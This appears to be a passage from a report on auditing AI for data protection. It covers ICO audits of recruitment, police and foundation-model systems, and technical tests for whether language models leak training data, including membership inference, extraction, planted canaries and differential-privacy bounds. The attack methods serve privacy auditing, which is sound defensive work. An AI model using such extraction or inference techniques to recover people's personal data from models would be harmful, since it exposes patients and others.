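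| Retention | Delete data when it is no longer necessary | A retention schedule, and deletion records that match it |
| Controller and processor roles | Take on the duties that fit what it actually does | Contracts, written instructions, and design documents showing whose data trains which model |

Deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with an old one takes much more judgement than comparing deletion records with a schedule. According to the law firm Edwin Coe's *The Law and AI*, the ICO regards developing a generative AI model and developing an application based on it as different purposes. The hospital's supplier therefore cannot assume that permission to summarise notes includes permission to train a model on them.

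### Data protection impact assessments

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written analysis of the risks that processing personal data poses to people and of the measures to address those risks. The law requires one before any processing that is likely to create a high risk. The ICO considers almost all AI tools that handle personal data to fall into this category. If a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, the organisation must consult the regulator before processing starts. Similar rules apply to law enforcement, and London's Metropolitan Police cites them in its DPIA for using facial recognition to search stored images.

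A DPIA should describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out the safeguards. For the hospital, this would include asking whether the software could work on notes without names, or run on the hospital's own computers so that no notes leave the building.

The auditor checks that a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) exists and reads it closely. Its date shows whether the organisation wrote it before or after making the important decisions. The DPIA should address risks to patients, not to the supplier's reputation. Someone should also have checked that the promised safeguards are in place.

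Many real DPIAs fail such a reading. According to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), the ICO investigated Snap's My AI chatbot and was concerned that the original DPIAs had not properly assessed the risks of targeting 13- to 17-year-olds with advertising. In *Met Palantir pilot* (2026), Computer Weekly found gaps in a DPIA that the Metropolitan Police had completed for a trial of Palantir's data analysis software. The gaps concerned surveillance, transparency and consultation with staff.

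### The audits of AI recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO carried out voluntary audits of organisations that develop or provide AI tools for recruitment. Some tools searched databases for people who might suit a vacancy. Others scored applications, or assessed candidates through games and interviews. The ICO left out generative AI and tools that process biometric data, such as software that claims to detect emotions in video interviews. It published the combined findings in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024).

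The audits had ten areas of scope:

- the management of privacy, including staff training and senior oversight
- data minimisation and purpose limitation
- relationships with third parties
- information security
- transparency
- DPIAs and risk management
- trade-offs between privacy and other interests
- the use of personal data to train and test AI
- accuracy, fairness and bias
- human review of the AI's outputs

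Data protection audits of AI examine accuracy and bias as well as privacy, because data protection law requires organisations to use personal data fairly and keep it accurate. One provider had launched its tool without planning an accuracy test, relying on the tool being "at least better than random". The ICO tolerated this only because the tool gave rough grades in a few limited areas and trained recruiters could change them. It would not usually accept that standard for a tool that made hiring decisions by itself.

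The auditors read policies and procedures, interviewed privacy and technical staff, and reviewed design documents, system specifications and management reports. They examined the same areas at every organisation to identify common problems.

#### Scraped profiles

Some providers had built databases of potential candidates by copying profiles in bulk from job networking sites and social media, or by buying such copies from data vendors. The information came from millions of people, who were rarely aware of it. Some of these providers could not show that this use was compatible with the purpose for which people had posted the information.

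One company had bought profiles without checking where the vendors had got them. Its privacy notice said that it kept profiles for a year, but the year restarted whenever the company added information to a profile, so it was keeping most of its database indefinitely. An auditor who read only the notice would have passed the company on retention.

Another company had not told people that it held their profiles, relying on a legal exemption for cases where informing them would take "disproportionate effort". It had every candidate's name and email address, but the ICO found that it had not considered how it could contact them, so it could not justify using the exemption.

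#### Guessed gender and ethnicity

Several providers estimated candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names. They generally did this to check their tools for bias, but the ICO objected to the method. Inferred ethnicity is still special category data, and some providers had not identified a legal condition for processing it. Candidates often did not know about the estimates and had no access to them.

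The guesses were also poorly suited to testing for bias. Providers could place people only in broad groups such as "white", "black" and "Asian", and could not estimate most of the other characteristics that British equality law protects. A tool could therefore discriminate without the bias test detecting it. The ICO recommended asking candidates for this information directly, for example through an optional survey after the recruitment process.

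One company let recruiters use its guesses about candidates' gender and ethnicity to filter people in or out of search results, rather than using them to reduce bias. The ICO considered this unlikely to be fair or to have a lawful basis.

#### Providers that called themselves processors

Providers have an incentive to call themselves processors, because the duties to have a lawful basis and to inform candidates then fall mainly on the recruiter. Some providers tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to recruiters, often through vague contracts.

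The ICO decided whether each company was a controller or a processor by what it did rather than by what its contract said. One company and its recruiters had agreed in writing that the company was a processor. But it had built its candidate database before signing up the recruiters who would use it, and had trained its search tool independently of them. The ICO concluded that the company was the controller, because recruiters could not have controlled work done before they were involved. Because the company had assumed it was a processor, it had never identified a lawful basis for building the database.

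By the same reasoning, a provider that trains one central model on data from all its clients' candidates is a controller for that training. Some providers avoided this by building the basic tool without personal data and giving each recruiter a separate version, which they trained only on that recruiter's candidate data and as the recruiter instructed. The ICO cited this as good practice. Using separate versions also reduces the harm from any leak, since each version learns from only one recruiter's candidates.

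Confusion about roles affects candidates directly. One provider's privacy policy referred candidates to the recruiters' policies, which referred them back to the provider's. Another company asked its own job applicants to consent to the use of its AI tool. If they refused, it processed their data anyway on a different legal ground, so they had no real choice.

#### What came of the recommendations

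The ICO made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The organisations accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and 3% in part. They gave the audits an average rating of 9.7 out of 10 for improving their understanding of the privacy risks in their tools. The ratings did not include job applicants' views.

The ICO has given differing accounts of whether organisations carried out the recommendations they accepted. In its press release, the ICO (2024) said it had followed up with the organisations and confirmed that they had implemented the recommended actions. In the full report, it said only that it had followed up with certain organisations that had significant outstanding risks or areas of non-compliance, and confirmed that they had done work "towards implementing" the recommendations. The report's account is probably the accurate one, since one audited organisation quoted in the press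 release said it was still working on the agreed actions.

### Police facial recognition

The ICO's next formal audits of AI were of police forces. Its 2025 strategy planned formal audits for no one else, according to Mondaq's *UK Information Commissioner's Office launches AI and biometrics strategy*. Police mainly use live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, and retrospective facial recognition, which compares a stored image with a database. A false match can lead to a wrongful stop or arrest.

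The first of these audits, published in August 2025, covered South Wales Police and Gwent Police. Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* reports that the ICO had agreed the scope with the two forces. The ICO found a "high level of assurance" about the forces' processes and procedures. Biometric Update's *ICO 'encouraged' by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law* describes this more broadly, as a finding that the forces' use of the technology complied with the law.

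The ICO explained in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that its later audit of Leicestershire Police covered retrospective searches because the force was not using live facial recognition at the time. Essex Police found possible problems with accuracy and bias and paused its live deployments before its audit. The ICO made 107 recommendations across five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

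The ICO's audit of the Metropolitan Police followed on 20 November 2026, with 29 recommendations, three of them urgent. The average for the five earlier forces was about 21. The higher number doesn't show that the Metropolitan Police was worse, because one serious fault can matter more than many minor ones. The timing of the audit matters more than the number of recommendations. Garbett (2026) points out in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that the force had used live facial recognition operationally since 2020. Londoners had therefore lived with the technology for about six years before the audit.

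An audit of one system also gives no information about other systems. In October 2026, the ICO took action against the Metropolitan Police over Auror, a platform that retailers use to share reports and video of shoplifting. *Free to use, never approved* (Heaton, 2026) describes how police staff used Auror from March 2023 to September 2024, although the force had never approved it. They created around 500 accounts and, in the last nine months of that period, uploaded personal information about 179 people, three of them under 18. The force said its officers had acted in good faith.

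*ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Met received both a reprimand and an enforcement notice. Even a good audit would not have found the problem if it was limited to facial recognition. An organisation can hardly give an auditor documents about a system its managers have not approved.

### The supervision of foundation model developers

Foundation models are large AI models that companies adapt for many purposes, such as chatbots and the hospital's summarising software. Developers train them on huge collections of text and images, which contain personal data about people who have never dealt with the developer.

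In 2025, the ICO set up a programme to supervise the developers of such models. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the ICO chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, share of the UK market and use of riskier training data. The ICO paused its work with one of them, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot.

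The ICO reported on the other ten on 8 October 2026. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. According to *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026), the ICO requires developers to identify a lawful basis for training, provide meaningful transparency, let people exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards "materially reduce risk".

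These requirements resemble audit criteria, but the programme's headline result described changes at the ten companies rather than giving verdicts on them. The companies had "made, or committed to make" changes, including clearer information for the public, better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards. That phrase does not separate completed changes from promised ones, which are very different evidence. The ICO says it is monitoring progress.

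The programme also exposed a problem the recruitment audits had not. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports the ICO's view that current training practices make it technically difficult to comply with UK data protection law. The ICO has raised this with the government.

Special category data is the clearest case. A developer that collects text from across the web will almost certainly pick up details of people's health, religion and politics. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, explains that none of the GDPR's conditions for using such data fits model development neatly. Draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, suggest a partial way out. Incidental collection may escape the strict ban, case by case, if four conditions hold:

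- the processing resembles the work of a search engine
- the developer did not intend to collect such data
- it was genuinely hard to know beforehand whether the collection would include any
- the developer takes measures to prevent the data from spreading

An auditor who applied the ban literally might have to fail every large developer, which would give the public no way to tell a careful company from a careless one. Asking for a material reduction in risk allows that comparison but makes the criterion vaguer.

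Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, pose a further problem for the criteria. SCL's *ICO issues report on agentic AI* lists the risk that organisations will define purposes too broadly in order to allow for open-ended tasks. If the hospital's software became an agent whose purpose was "to assist clinical staff", hardly any use of patients' notes would fall outside that purpose, so purpose limitation would be easy to satisfy and would protect patients very little.

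### Compulsory audits in China and risk assessments in California

The British recruitment audits depended on the organisations' consent, whereas China's Personal Information Protection Law requires regular compliance audits. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued detailed measures for these audits that took effect on 1 May 2025. An organisation that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people must hold an audit at least once every two years, using either its own staff or a professional firm.

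The authorities can also order an audit by an outside firm when they find serious risks, or after an incident that compromises the information of more than a million people or the sensitive information of more than 100,000. A firm may not audit the same organisation more than three times in a row, which limits how close the two can become. An annex lists what auditors should examine, including legal grounds, notices to individuals and automated decisions.

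California's rules took effect on 1 January 2026 and require risk assessments, which are closer to DPIAs than to audits. Businesses covered by the state's privacy law must assess certain activities before starting them, including selling personal information, processing sensitive information, using automated technology for significant decisions such as hiring, and training facial recognition systems. They must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change in the activity.

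Businesses have until 31 December 2027 to complete assessments of activities that were under way before 2026. Their first submissions to the California Privacy Protection Agency are due by 1 April 2028. These will contain summary information and a signed statement, although the agency can demand the full assessments. It is too early to know how well the rules work.

The Californian rules address whether processing is worth its risks more directly than a compliance checklist does. Their stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing when the risks to consumers' privacy outweigh the benefits. But the business itself weighs the risks against the benefits, and it may count benefits to itself.

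### Does compliance mean that privacy is safe?

Even if the hospital's supplier passes a data protection audit, patients' privacy could still be at risk for several reasons.

AI products change quickly, so a supplier's product may have changed since its audit. The ICO describes its recruitment findings as a "snapshot in time". One provider of game-based assessments had not reviewed its DPIAs since 2019, despite several significant changes to its tool. A two-year audit cycle, like China's, could miss many versions of a model. California's 45-day rule suits software better because it is tied to changes in the activity as well as to the calendar.

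The documents may also differ from what happens in practice. The ICO's methods can reveal some of these differences, as the database with the restarting one-year clock shows. But the method described in the recruitment report was limited to reading and interviewing, and did not include attacking the tools to see what data they would reveal. Technical tests are needed to find out whether a model reveals personal data from its training.

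Regulators know that documents alone are weak evidence. Some model developers rely on licences and terms of use to make their business customers handle personal data properly. In its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024), the ICO said that these developers would have to demonstrate that the terms contain effective data protection requirements. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of British regulators that includes the ICO, likewise expects safeguards to be "effective in practice" (*Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models*). An auditor applying this standard will want to see cases in which the developer enforced its terms.

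Another weakness of voluntary audits is that the companies with the most to hide have the best reason to decline them, so the recruitment findings may make the industry look better than it is. The report also anonymises the companies in its case studies, so an employer cannot use it to avoid the provider that kept profiles indefinitely.

There is a reasonable case for this approach. Companies that volunteer are more likely to speak openly, and the ICO can compel an audit when it needs to. It can also reach organisations it never audits by sharing its recommendations. Local Government Lawyer reports that the ICO says its police recommendations are meant to guide every force that uses facial recognition. Sharing recommendations is sensible for common faults, such as missing retention schedules, but works less well for faults that an organisation doesn't know it has.

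The hardest problem is that lawful processing can still be intrusive. For example, the hospital could extend its software to analyse recordings of consultations for signs that patients were lying about how much they drink. Even if it found a legal ground, put up notices, encrypted the recordings and deleted them after a month, patients might still feel watched and tell their doctors less.

In principle, the law already deals with this. Processing has to be fair, necessary and proportionate, so the hospital could fail if a less intrusive method, such as asking patients, would work as well. But this protection depends on organisations judging necessity and proportionality properly, which is the part of compliance they do worst. The ICO found that many DPIAs for recruitment tools lacked a meaningful assessment of either, and did not consider alternatives that used less personal data. Almost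 no providers had asked the wider public whether they would expect their information to be used in this way. An audit can therefore protect people from intrusion that looks lawful only if the auditor examines those judgements as carefully as the encryption and the contracts.

An audit can also find faults that may not have reduced anyone's privacy, such as an undated data protection impact assessment. When a report gives only the number of recommendations, readers will find it hard to tell such faults from the secret collection of millions of profiles.

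The ICO does not equate privacy with compliance, which it calls "a minimum threshold" in *Innovation opportunities*, its discussion of what it would like to see from AI agents. It also says that it will intervene when organisations expose people to avoidable harm, and the actions over Auror and Grok show that it can do more than make recommendations.

The ICO's claims about results are less convincing. In *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026), the ICO credits its work with changes to generative AI products at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, and says an estimated 18 million AI users in the UK will benefit. But that figure is an estimate of everyone in the UK who uses AI. To show that they benefited, the ICO would need to count the people who use the changed products and compare the results with a baseline.

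## How can auditors test whether a model reveals personal data?

An auditor has to test the hospital supplier's model itself to find out whether it can still reproduce the patients' notes it was trained on. The two main tests are membership inference, which looks for signs that a particular record was in the training data, and extraction, which measures how much of a record the model reproduces. Both concern training data. An assistant can also leak what users tell it during a conversation, but in other ways.

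### How models memorise

A language model learns to predict the next word of its training text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Most of what it learns is general, such as the usual layout of a discharge letter. But it can also improve its predictions by storing details of a single document, which researchers call memorisation.

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, uses faces to explain how memorising differs from generalising in *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for volunteers to try out its auditing software. A model that generalises has learned what a face looks like without memorising the face of individual number 4589. Models usually predict memorised data with unusual confidence and very little error, so the tests look for that pattern.

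The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) lists warning signs that a model may have memorised personal data. These include rare or duplicated records, a large number of parameters relative to the amount of data, and personal data in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a particular job. A patient with a rare disease whose notes appear in several files is therefore at higher risk than one with a broken wrist. The CNIL warns that a model without these signs may still have memorised some data.

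### Membership inference

Revealing that someone's record was in a training set can in itself harm that person. If a supplier trained a model only on notes from an HIV clinic, anyone who can show that a person's notes were among them knows that the person attended the clinic.

A membership inference test gives each record a score, usually based on how well the model predicts it, and labels the record a "member" of the training data if the score passes a threshold. But some text is easy to predict even if it was not in the training data. The strongest tests correct for this with reference models. The auditor trains many models similar to the one under audit, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group the audited model resembles.

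To measure how well a test works, the auditor needs records that were in the training data and comparable records that were not. The true positive rate is the share of the first group that the test correctly names as members, and the false positive rate is the share of the second group that it wrongly names. Suppose an auditor tries two tests on 1,000 records of each kind:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
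| True positive rate | 10% (100 of 1,000) | 60% (600 of 1,000) |
| False positive rate | 0.1% (1 of 1,000) | 40% (400 of 1,000) |
| Average accuracy | 55% | 60% |
| Chance that a person it names was in the training data, if 1 in 100 people were | 50% | 1.5% |

Test B has the higher average accuracy but provides almost no evidence about any particular person. Test A misses 900 of the 1,000 members, so its average accuracy is barely better than random guessing, but it identifies the other 100 with only one false alarm. Auditors report the true positive rate at a low, fixed false positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%, because an average can hide a small group of people whose data the model reveals almost with certainty.

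For years it was unclear how well these tests work on language models, because the strongest ones require training many extra models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters on web text, and used 128 reference models for each main test.

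The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a test gives a randomly chosen member of the training data a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. It ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 across six model sizes, each trained for one pass through the amount of text usually recommended for its size. Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable. Repetition mattered more than model size. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its data, but 0.744 after two passes through half as much data.

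These results are fairly reassuring about text that is used only once in training. They are less reassuring for the hospital, because developers often train on a small fine-tuning dataset several times. The largest models in the study were also far smaller than today's leading models, and the AUC is an average, so it has the same weakness as average accuracy.

Hayes and colleagues also explain why some earlier studies looked more successful, with AUCs of around 0.8. Those studies used text from after the model's training cutoff as non-members, so a test could score well by detecting newer topics. An auditor who compared last year's patient notes with this year's would make the same mistake.

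### Extraction

An extraction test typically gives the model the opening of a training record and measures how closely the model's continuation matches the rest. The auditor also needs a control group, because a model can guess the end of a standard sentence without having seen it in training. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, check whether a model reproduces the last ten tokens (words or parts of words) of a 60-token passage, allowing up to five small errors. They count the successes on training passages and subtract the successes on passages that were never in the training data.

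Auditors can also plant test records, known as canaries, in the training data before training starts. The auditor then knows exactly which records the model saw, and a leak harms nobody because the records are invented. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) illustrates an older measure called exposure, which compares a planted record with all the alternatives it might have been:

exposure = log₂(number of possible records) − log₂(rank of the planted record)

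*Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) planted sentences containing a random six-digit ID number, which has a million possible values. If the model gives the planted number the highest probability of the million, the exposure is log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.93. If the planted number ranks 1,000th, the exposure is about 10. The model is then unlikely to produce the number unprompted, but it has still narrowed a million candidates to a thousand.

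Auditors can plant records only if the developer cooperates before or during training. An outside auditor who starts after the model's release has to use real training records, if the developer will provide them.

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the records most vulnerable to membership inference and those most vulnerable to extraction. A model that resists membership inference, the easier attack, may therefore still be vulnerable to extraction, so auditors need to run both tests.

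### Differential privacy

Tests can miss leaks. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect a trained model.

Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

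P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, adding or removing one patient's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less anyone can learn from the model about whether the record was there. The table shows what different values permit when δ is negligible:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | Best chance of guessing correctly whether a record was included, if a coin toss decided |
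|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 88% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A supplier can therefore truthfully advertise differential privacy with an ε of 8 while promising very little.

The allowance δ (delta) covers rare cases in which the e^ε limit fails. It has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. A hospital that published one patient's record, chosen at random from 100,000, would satisfy the definition with an ε of 0 and a δ of 1 in 100,000, even though it would certainly have revealed somebody's record.

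Developers usually achieve differential privacy during training by limiting how far any single example can move the parameters, then adding random noise to each update so that the example's remaining influence is hard to detect.

### Turning test results into a bound on ε

The definition covers every possible set of results, so an auditor can choose a useful one. Let S be all the trained models for which a membership test gives the verdict "this record was in the training data", and let D be the dataset that contains the record. Then P[M(D) ∈ S] is the test's true positive rate (TPR), and P[M(D′) ∈ S] is its false positive rate (FPR). Substituting them into the definition gives a limit that applies to every membership test, however clever:

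TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Rearranged, this becomes a lower bound on ε:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose a test has a true positive rate of 20% at a false positive rate of 1%, and δ is negligible. Then ε is at least ln(0.20/0.01), or about 3.0. If the supplier claimed an ε of 2, the claim is false, because an ε of 2 would limit the true positive rate to about 7.4%.

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) explains that a mathematical proof gives an upper bound on ε and an audit gives a lower bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, the proof or the code contains an error. Differential privacy claims are unusually easy to audit because the supplier states a number that the auditor can try to refute.

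#### Sampling error

The 20% and 1% are estimates from a limited number of trials, so the auditor can't simply state a bound of 3.0. A cautious auditor puts the lowest plausible true positive rate and the highest plausible false positive rate into the formula. *UniAud* (2025) describes the standard way to find these values, using Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are calculated directly from the number of successes and trials.

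Suppose the auditor trains many models with a record and equally many without it, and applies the test to each. For the same observed rates, the bounds at 95% confidence would be roughly:

| Models trained with the record, and without it | "In the training data" verdicts, with and without the record | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 20 and 1 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 200 and 10 | 2.3 |
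| 10,000 and 10,000 | 2,000 and 100 | 2.8 |

The auditor could use 2,000 models to refute a claim that ε is 2, but 200 would not be enough. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false positives, since one false positive in 100 trials is consistent with a true rate above 5%.

#### Why a low bound does not prove privacy

A lower bound of 0.8 means that ε is at least 0.8, but it could still be 8. The bound may be low because the model protects its training data well, because the auditor ran too few trials, or because the test was weak.

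*Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) shows that stronger membership tests raised the lower bound on privacy loss by up to three times for image classifiers trained with differential privacy. The bound rose because the tests detected more of the leakage, not because the training method had become less private. An auditor who reports a low bound should therefore say how well the same test detects leaks in a model known to have them.

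### Auditing with one training run

Training a large language model 2,000 times for an audit is impractical, but Steinke and colleagues showed in 2023 that one training run can be enough. The auditor prepares many test records and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which records were included and may skip the unclear ones.

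If δ is zero, differential privacy limits the chance that any guess is right to e^ε/(1 + e^ε), the figure in the last column of the earlier table. Ninety correct guesses out of 100 would suggest an ε of about 2.2 and show, with 95% confidence, that ε is at least 1.6. The number of guesses limits how high a lower bound on ε the audit can establish. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would show only that ε is at least 3.5, with the same confidence, because a slightly less leaky model might give the same result by luck.

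One-run audits take much less computing than traditional ones but give weaker results. With enough training runs and the right datasets, a traditional audit can get as close as the auditor likes to the true ε. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains that the bounds from one-run audits are valid, meaning they are very unlikely to exceed the true ε, but that in experiments they seem to stay below it for some training procedures.

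One-run audits perform worse than audits with many runs, partly because the planted records interfere with one another. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) selects records that are easy to detect and interfere less. These gave better bounds than earlier test records and took up to 100 times less computation to make, but the one-run audits still performed worse.

### Better test records for language models

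The design of the planted records strongly affects the results. Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, built theirs from pairs of tokens that never occur together in the rest of the fine-tuning data. On a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, these records gave a true positive rate of 49.6% at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 4.2% for an earlier design. Ignoring sampling error, these rates imply an ε of at least 3.9 for the new design and 1.4 for the earlier one. An auditor who used the older records would have greatly overestimated the privacy of this kind of model.

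Panda and colleagues also audited a model whose developers could prove that ε was at most 4, and found a lower bound of about 1. This was an advance because they did it without training reference models or observing the training in progress. But the gap between the two bounds is still wide, and auditors cannot tell from the audit alone where the true value lies within it.

Mitchell and colleagues at Google Research argue that records made of strange token pairs are unlike anything a real user would write. They instead used a language model to generate test records, setting it to choose words more randomly than usual. These records resemble real text but are odd enough to stand out. The researchers planted 3,000 of them in emails from the energy company Enron, kept another 3,000 as a control group, and fine-tuned Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on the emails. When fine-tuning adjusted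 only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save money, the new records were easier to detect and extract than the earlier designs.

Mitchell and colleagues also tested synthetic data, which are invented records that a model produces after training on real ones. A hospital might share such records with researchers, believing that they contain nothing about real patients. But a record can influence the synthetic text without appearing in it word for word. They therefore trained a second model on the synthetic text and tested that model for the original planted records. This detected leaks that simpler comparisons of the texts missed. The best planted records for testing a model may be poor ones for testing its synthetic text. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) found that for synthetic text, a planted record must be one that the model both memorises and draws on when writing.

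### VaultGemma

Many developers apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning. The paper *VaultGemma* (2025) warns that calling the resulting models "private" creates a false sense of security, because the guarantee does not cover the much larger body of text from the first stage of training. Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters released in 2025, with differential privacy from the start, which made it somewhat less accurate. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that it gets fewer facts right than the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size.

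VaultGemma's guarantee is an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google also ran an extraction test, giving the model 50 tokens from training documents and checking whether it produced the next 50. The test detected no memorisation.

An auditor should check what the guarantee counts as one record. VaultGemma's guarantee counts each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, as a record, rather than each person. If information about someone appears in ten sequences, the guarantee for all ten together has an ε of 20, which rules out almost nothing. To protect patients this way, a hospital would have to treat all of a patient's data as one record.

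### When is a model anonymous in law?

These tests have legal consequences in the EU, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. If a model trained on personal data is itself anonymous, a company can use and share it without the GDPR's duties applying to the model. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out when regulators should accept a claim that a model is anonymous.

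According to the EDPB, personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and be recoverable, so containing only parameters does not make a model anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both of extracting training data about people directly from the model and of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Both conditions apply to "any data subject", so a model with a low average risk still fails if the risk is high for a few people.

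Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain personal data from a model, including their cost and the available technology. They may therefore expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a hospital's staff can reach. The EDPB lists membership inference and several forms of extraction among the attacks that tests could cover, and says that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. Developers have to document who did the testing, when and how. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documents that the measures were effective, it can find that the developer has failed its duty of accountability.

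#### The French method

The CNIL set out a testing procedure in January 2026. Developers first look for warning signs such as rare or duplicated records. In most cases they then have to attack their own model, starting with the easiest methods.

Its example resembles the note-summarising software. A hospital takes a language model trained on public text and fine-tunes it on medical reports from which it has removed the patients' names. Simple queries then extract personal data from the public text, but none from the reports. The hospital may stop testing there if it assumes that the medical data is as easy to extract as the public data. Or it may try stronger attacks to find out how exposed the reports are. Stopping takes less work, but the hospital must then protect the model as though anyone could read the reports.

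A developer can also build a system around a leaky model, with restricted access and output filters, and argue that using the system falls outside the GDPR. The CNIL always requires attack tests to support that argument. It also recommends that developers review their conclusions regularly, because extraction methods improve. If a later attack succeeds, the developer may have to report a data breach within 72 hours, and the CNIL can require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

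Few companies have the skills to run such tests. Researchers have published many methods, but mostly as experimental code with no common standard, according to the CNIL's *PANAME* (2025). PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models) is a project to create free software for these tests. The CNIL's partners are France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital regulation experts at PEReN, and a research project led by the computer science institute Inria.

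CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI published the first version of PANAME on 7 December 2026, as Lausson reported in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (2026). About thirty companies had volunteered to try it first, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. The software connects to a model, prepares the data, runs the attacks, calculates risk measures and writes a report. Its makers warn that a test that finds no leak cannot definitively rule one out.

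A shared tool should make audits easier to compare, and it lets a small hospital run tests that once needed a research team. But, as with any public test, developers may protect their models against the attacks in PANAME and neglect other attacks.

#### Proposals to change the definition of personal data

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, whether information is personal would depend on who holds it. If a model reproduced notes about "patient 4471", the notes could be personal data for the hospital, which knows who that is, but not for a company with no realistic way to find out. The same test result would then have different legal consequences for the hospital and the company.

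In February 2026, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor both criticised the new definition of personal data (Kaufmann, 2026, *EDPB and EDPS release much-anticipated joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus*). A draft circulated among governments that month dropped it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A later draft of 21 May also left it out, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026). On 1 July, the MEP drafting the European Parliament's position said the existing definition should stay (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). The change had therefore lost much of its support by the summer, and the EDPB's test of an insignificant likelihood remained the one for auditors to use.

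### What leakage rate counts as a pass?

No regulator appears to have set a numerical threshold, and neither the EDPB nor the CNIL puts a number on "insignificant". The Commission might have come closest. A working document from the Council of the EU (2026) shows that the Commission wanted to set technical criteria, with the EDPB's help, for applying its new definition, but governments' drafts removed that definition. Eticas's most severe band for memorised data starts at 30%, but that figure marks a very bad result and doesn't show what would be acceptable for patients' notes.

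Regulators have good reasons to hesitate. A rate means little unless we know which test produced it, as the jump from 4.2% to 49.6% shows. It also doesn't show how many people are affected. If a supplier trained a model on the notes of 50,000 patients and an extraction test succeeded for 0.01% of them, the model would have revealed the notes of five people. An auditor with access to the training data could test all 50,000 to remove sampling error, but a stronger test might still reveal more patients' notes.

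The lack of a numerical threshold is also a problem, because each developer decides for itself what is insignificant and can do so after seeing the results. Auditors can prevent this by specifying in advance the attacks, the level of access, the false positive rate, the number of trials, the confidence level and the result that would mean failure. For the hospital's software, one criterion might be that the model reproduces none of 1,000 patient records planted in its training data, each repeated as often as a real patient's notes might be.

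Auditors can hold a supplier that claims differential privacy to a stricter criterion. The supplier must prove, for example, that ε is at most 2 when each patient counts as one record, and the auditor's lower bound on ε must not exceed 2. The audit should also be powerful enough to detect a substantially worse model. This is currently difficult for language models. Panda and colleagues could establish a lower bound of only about 1 where the proven upper limit was 4.

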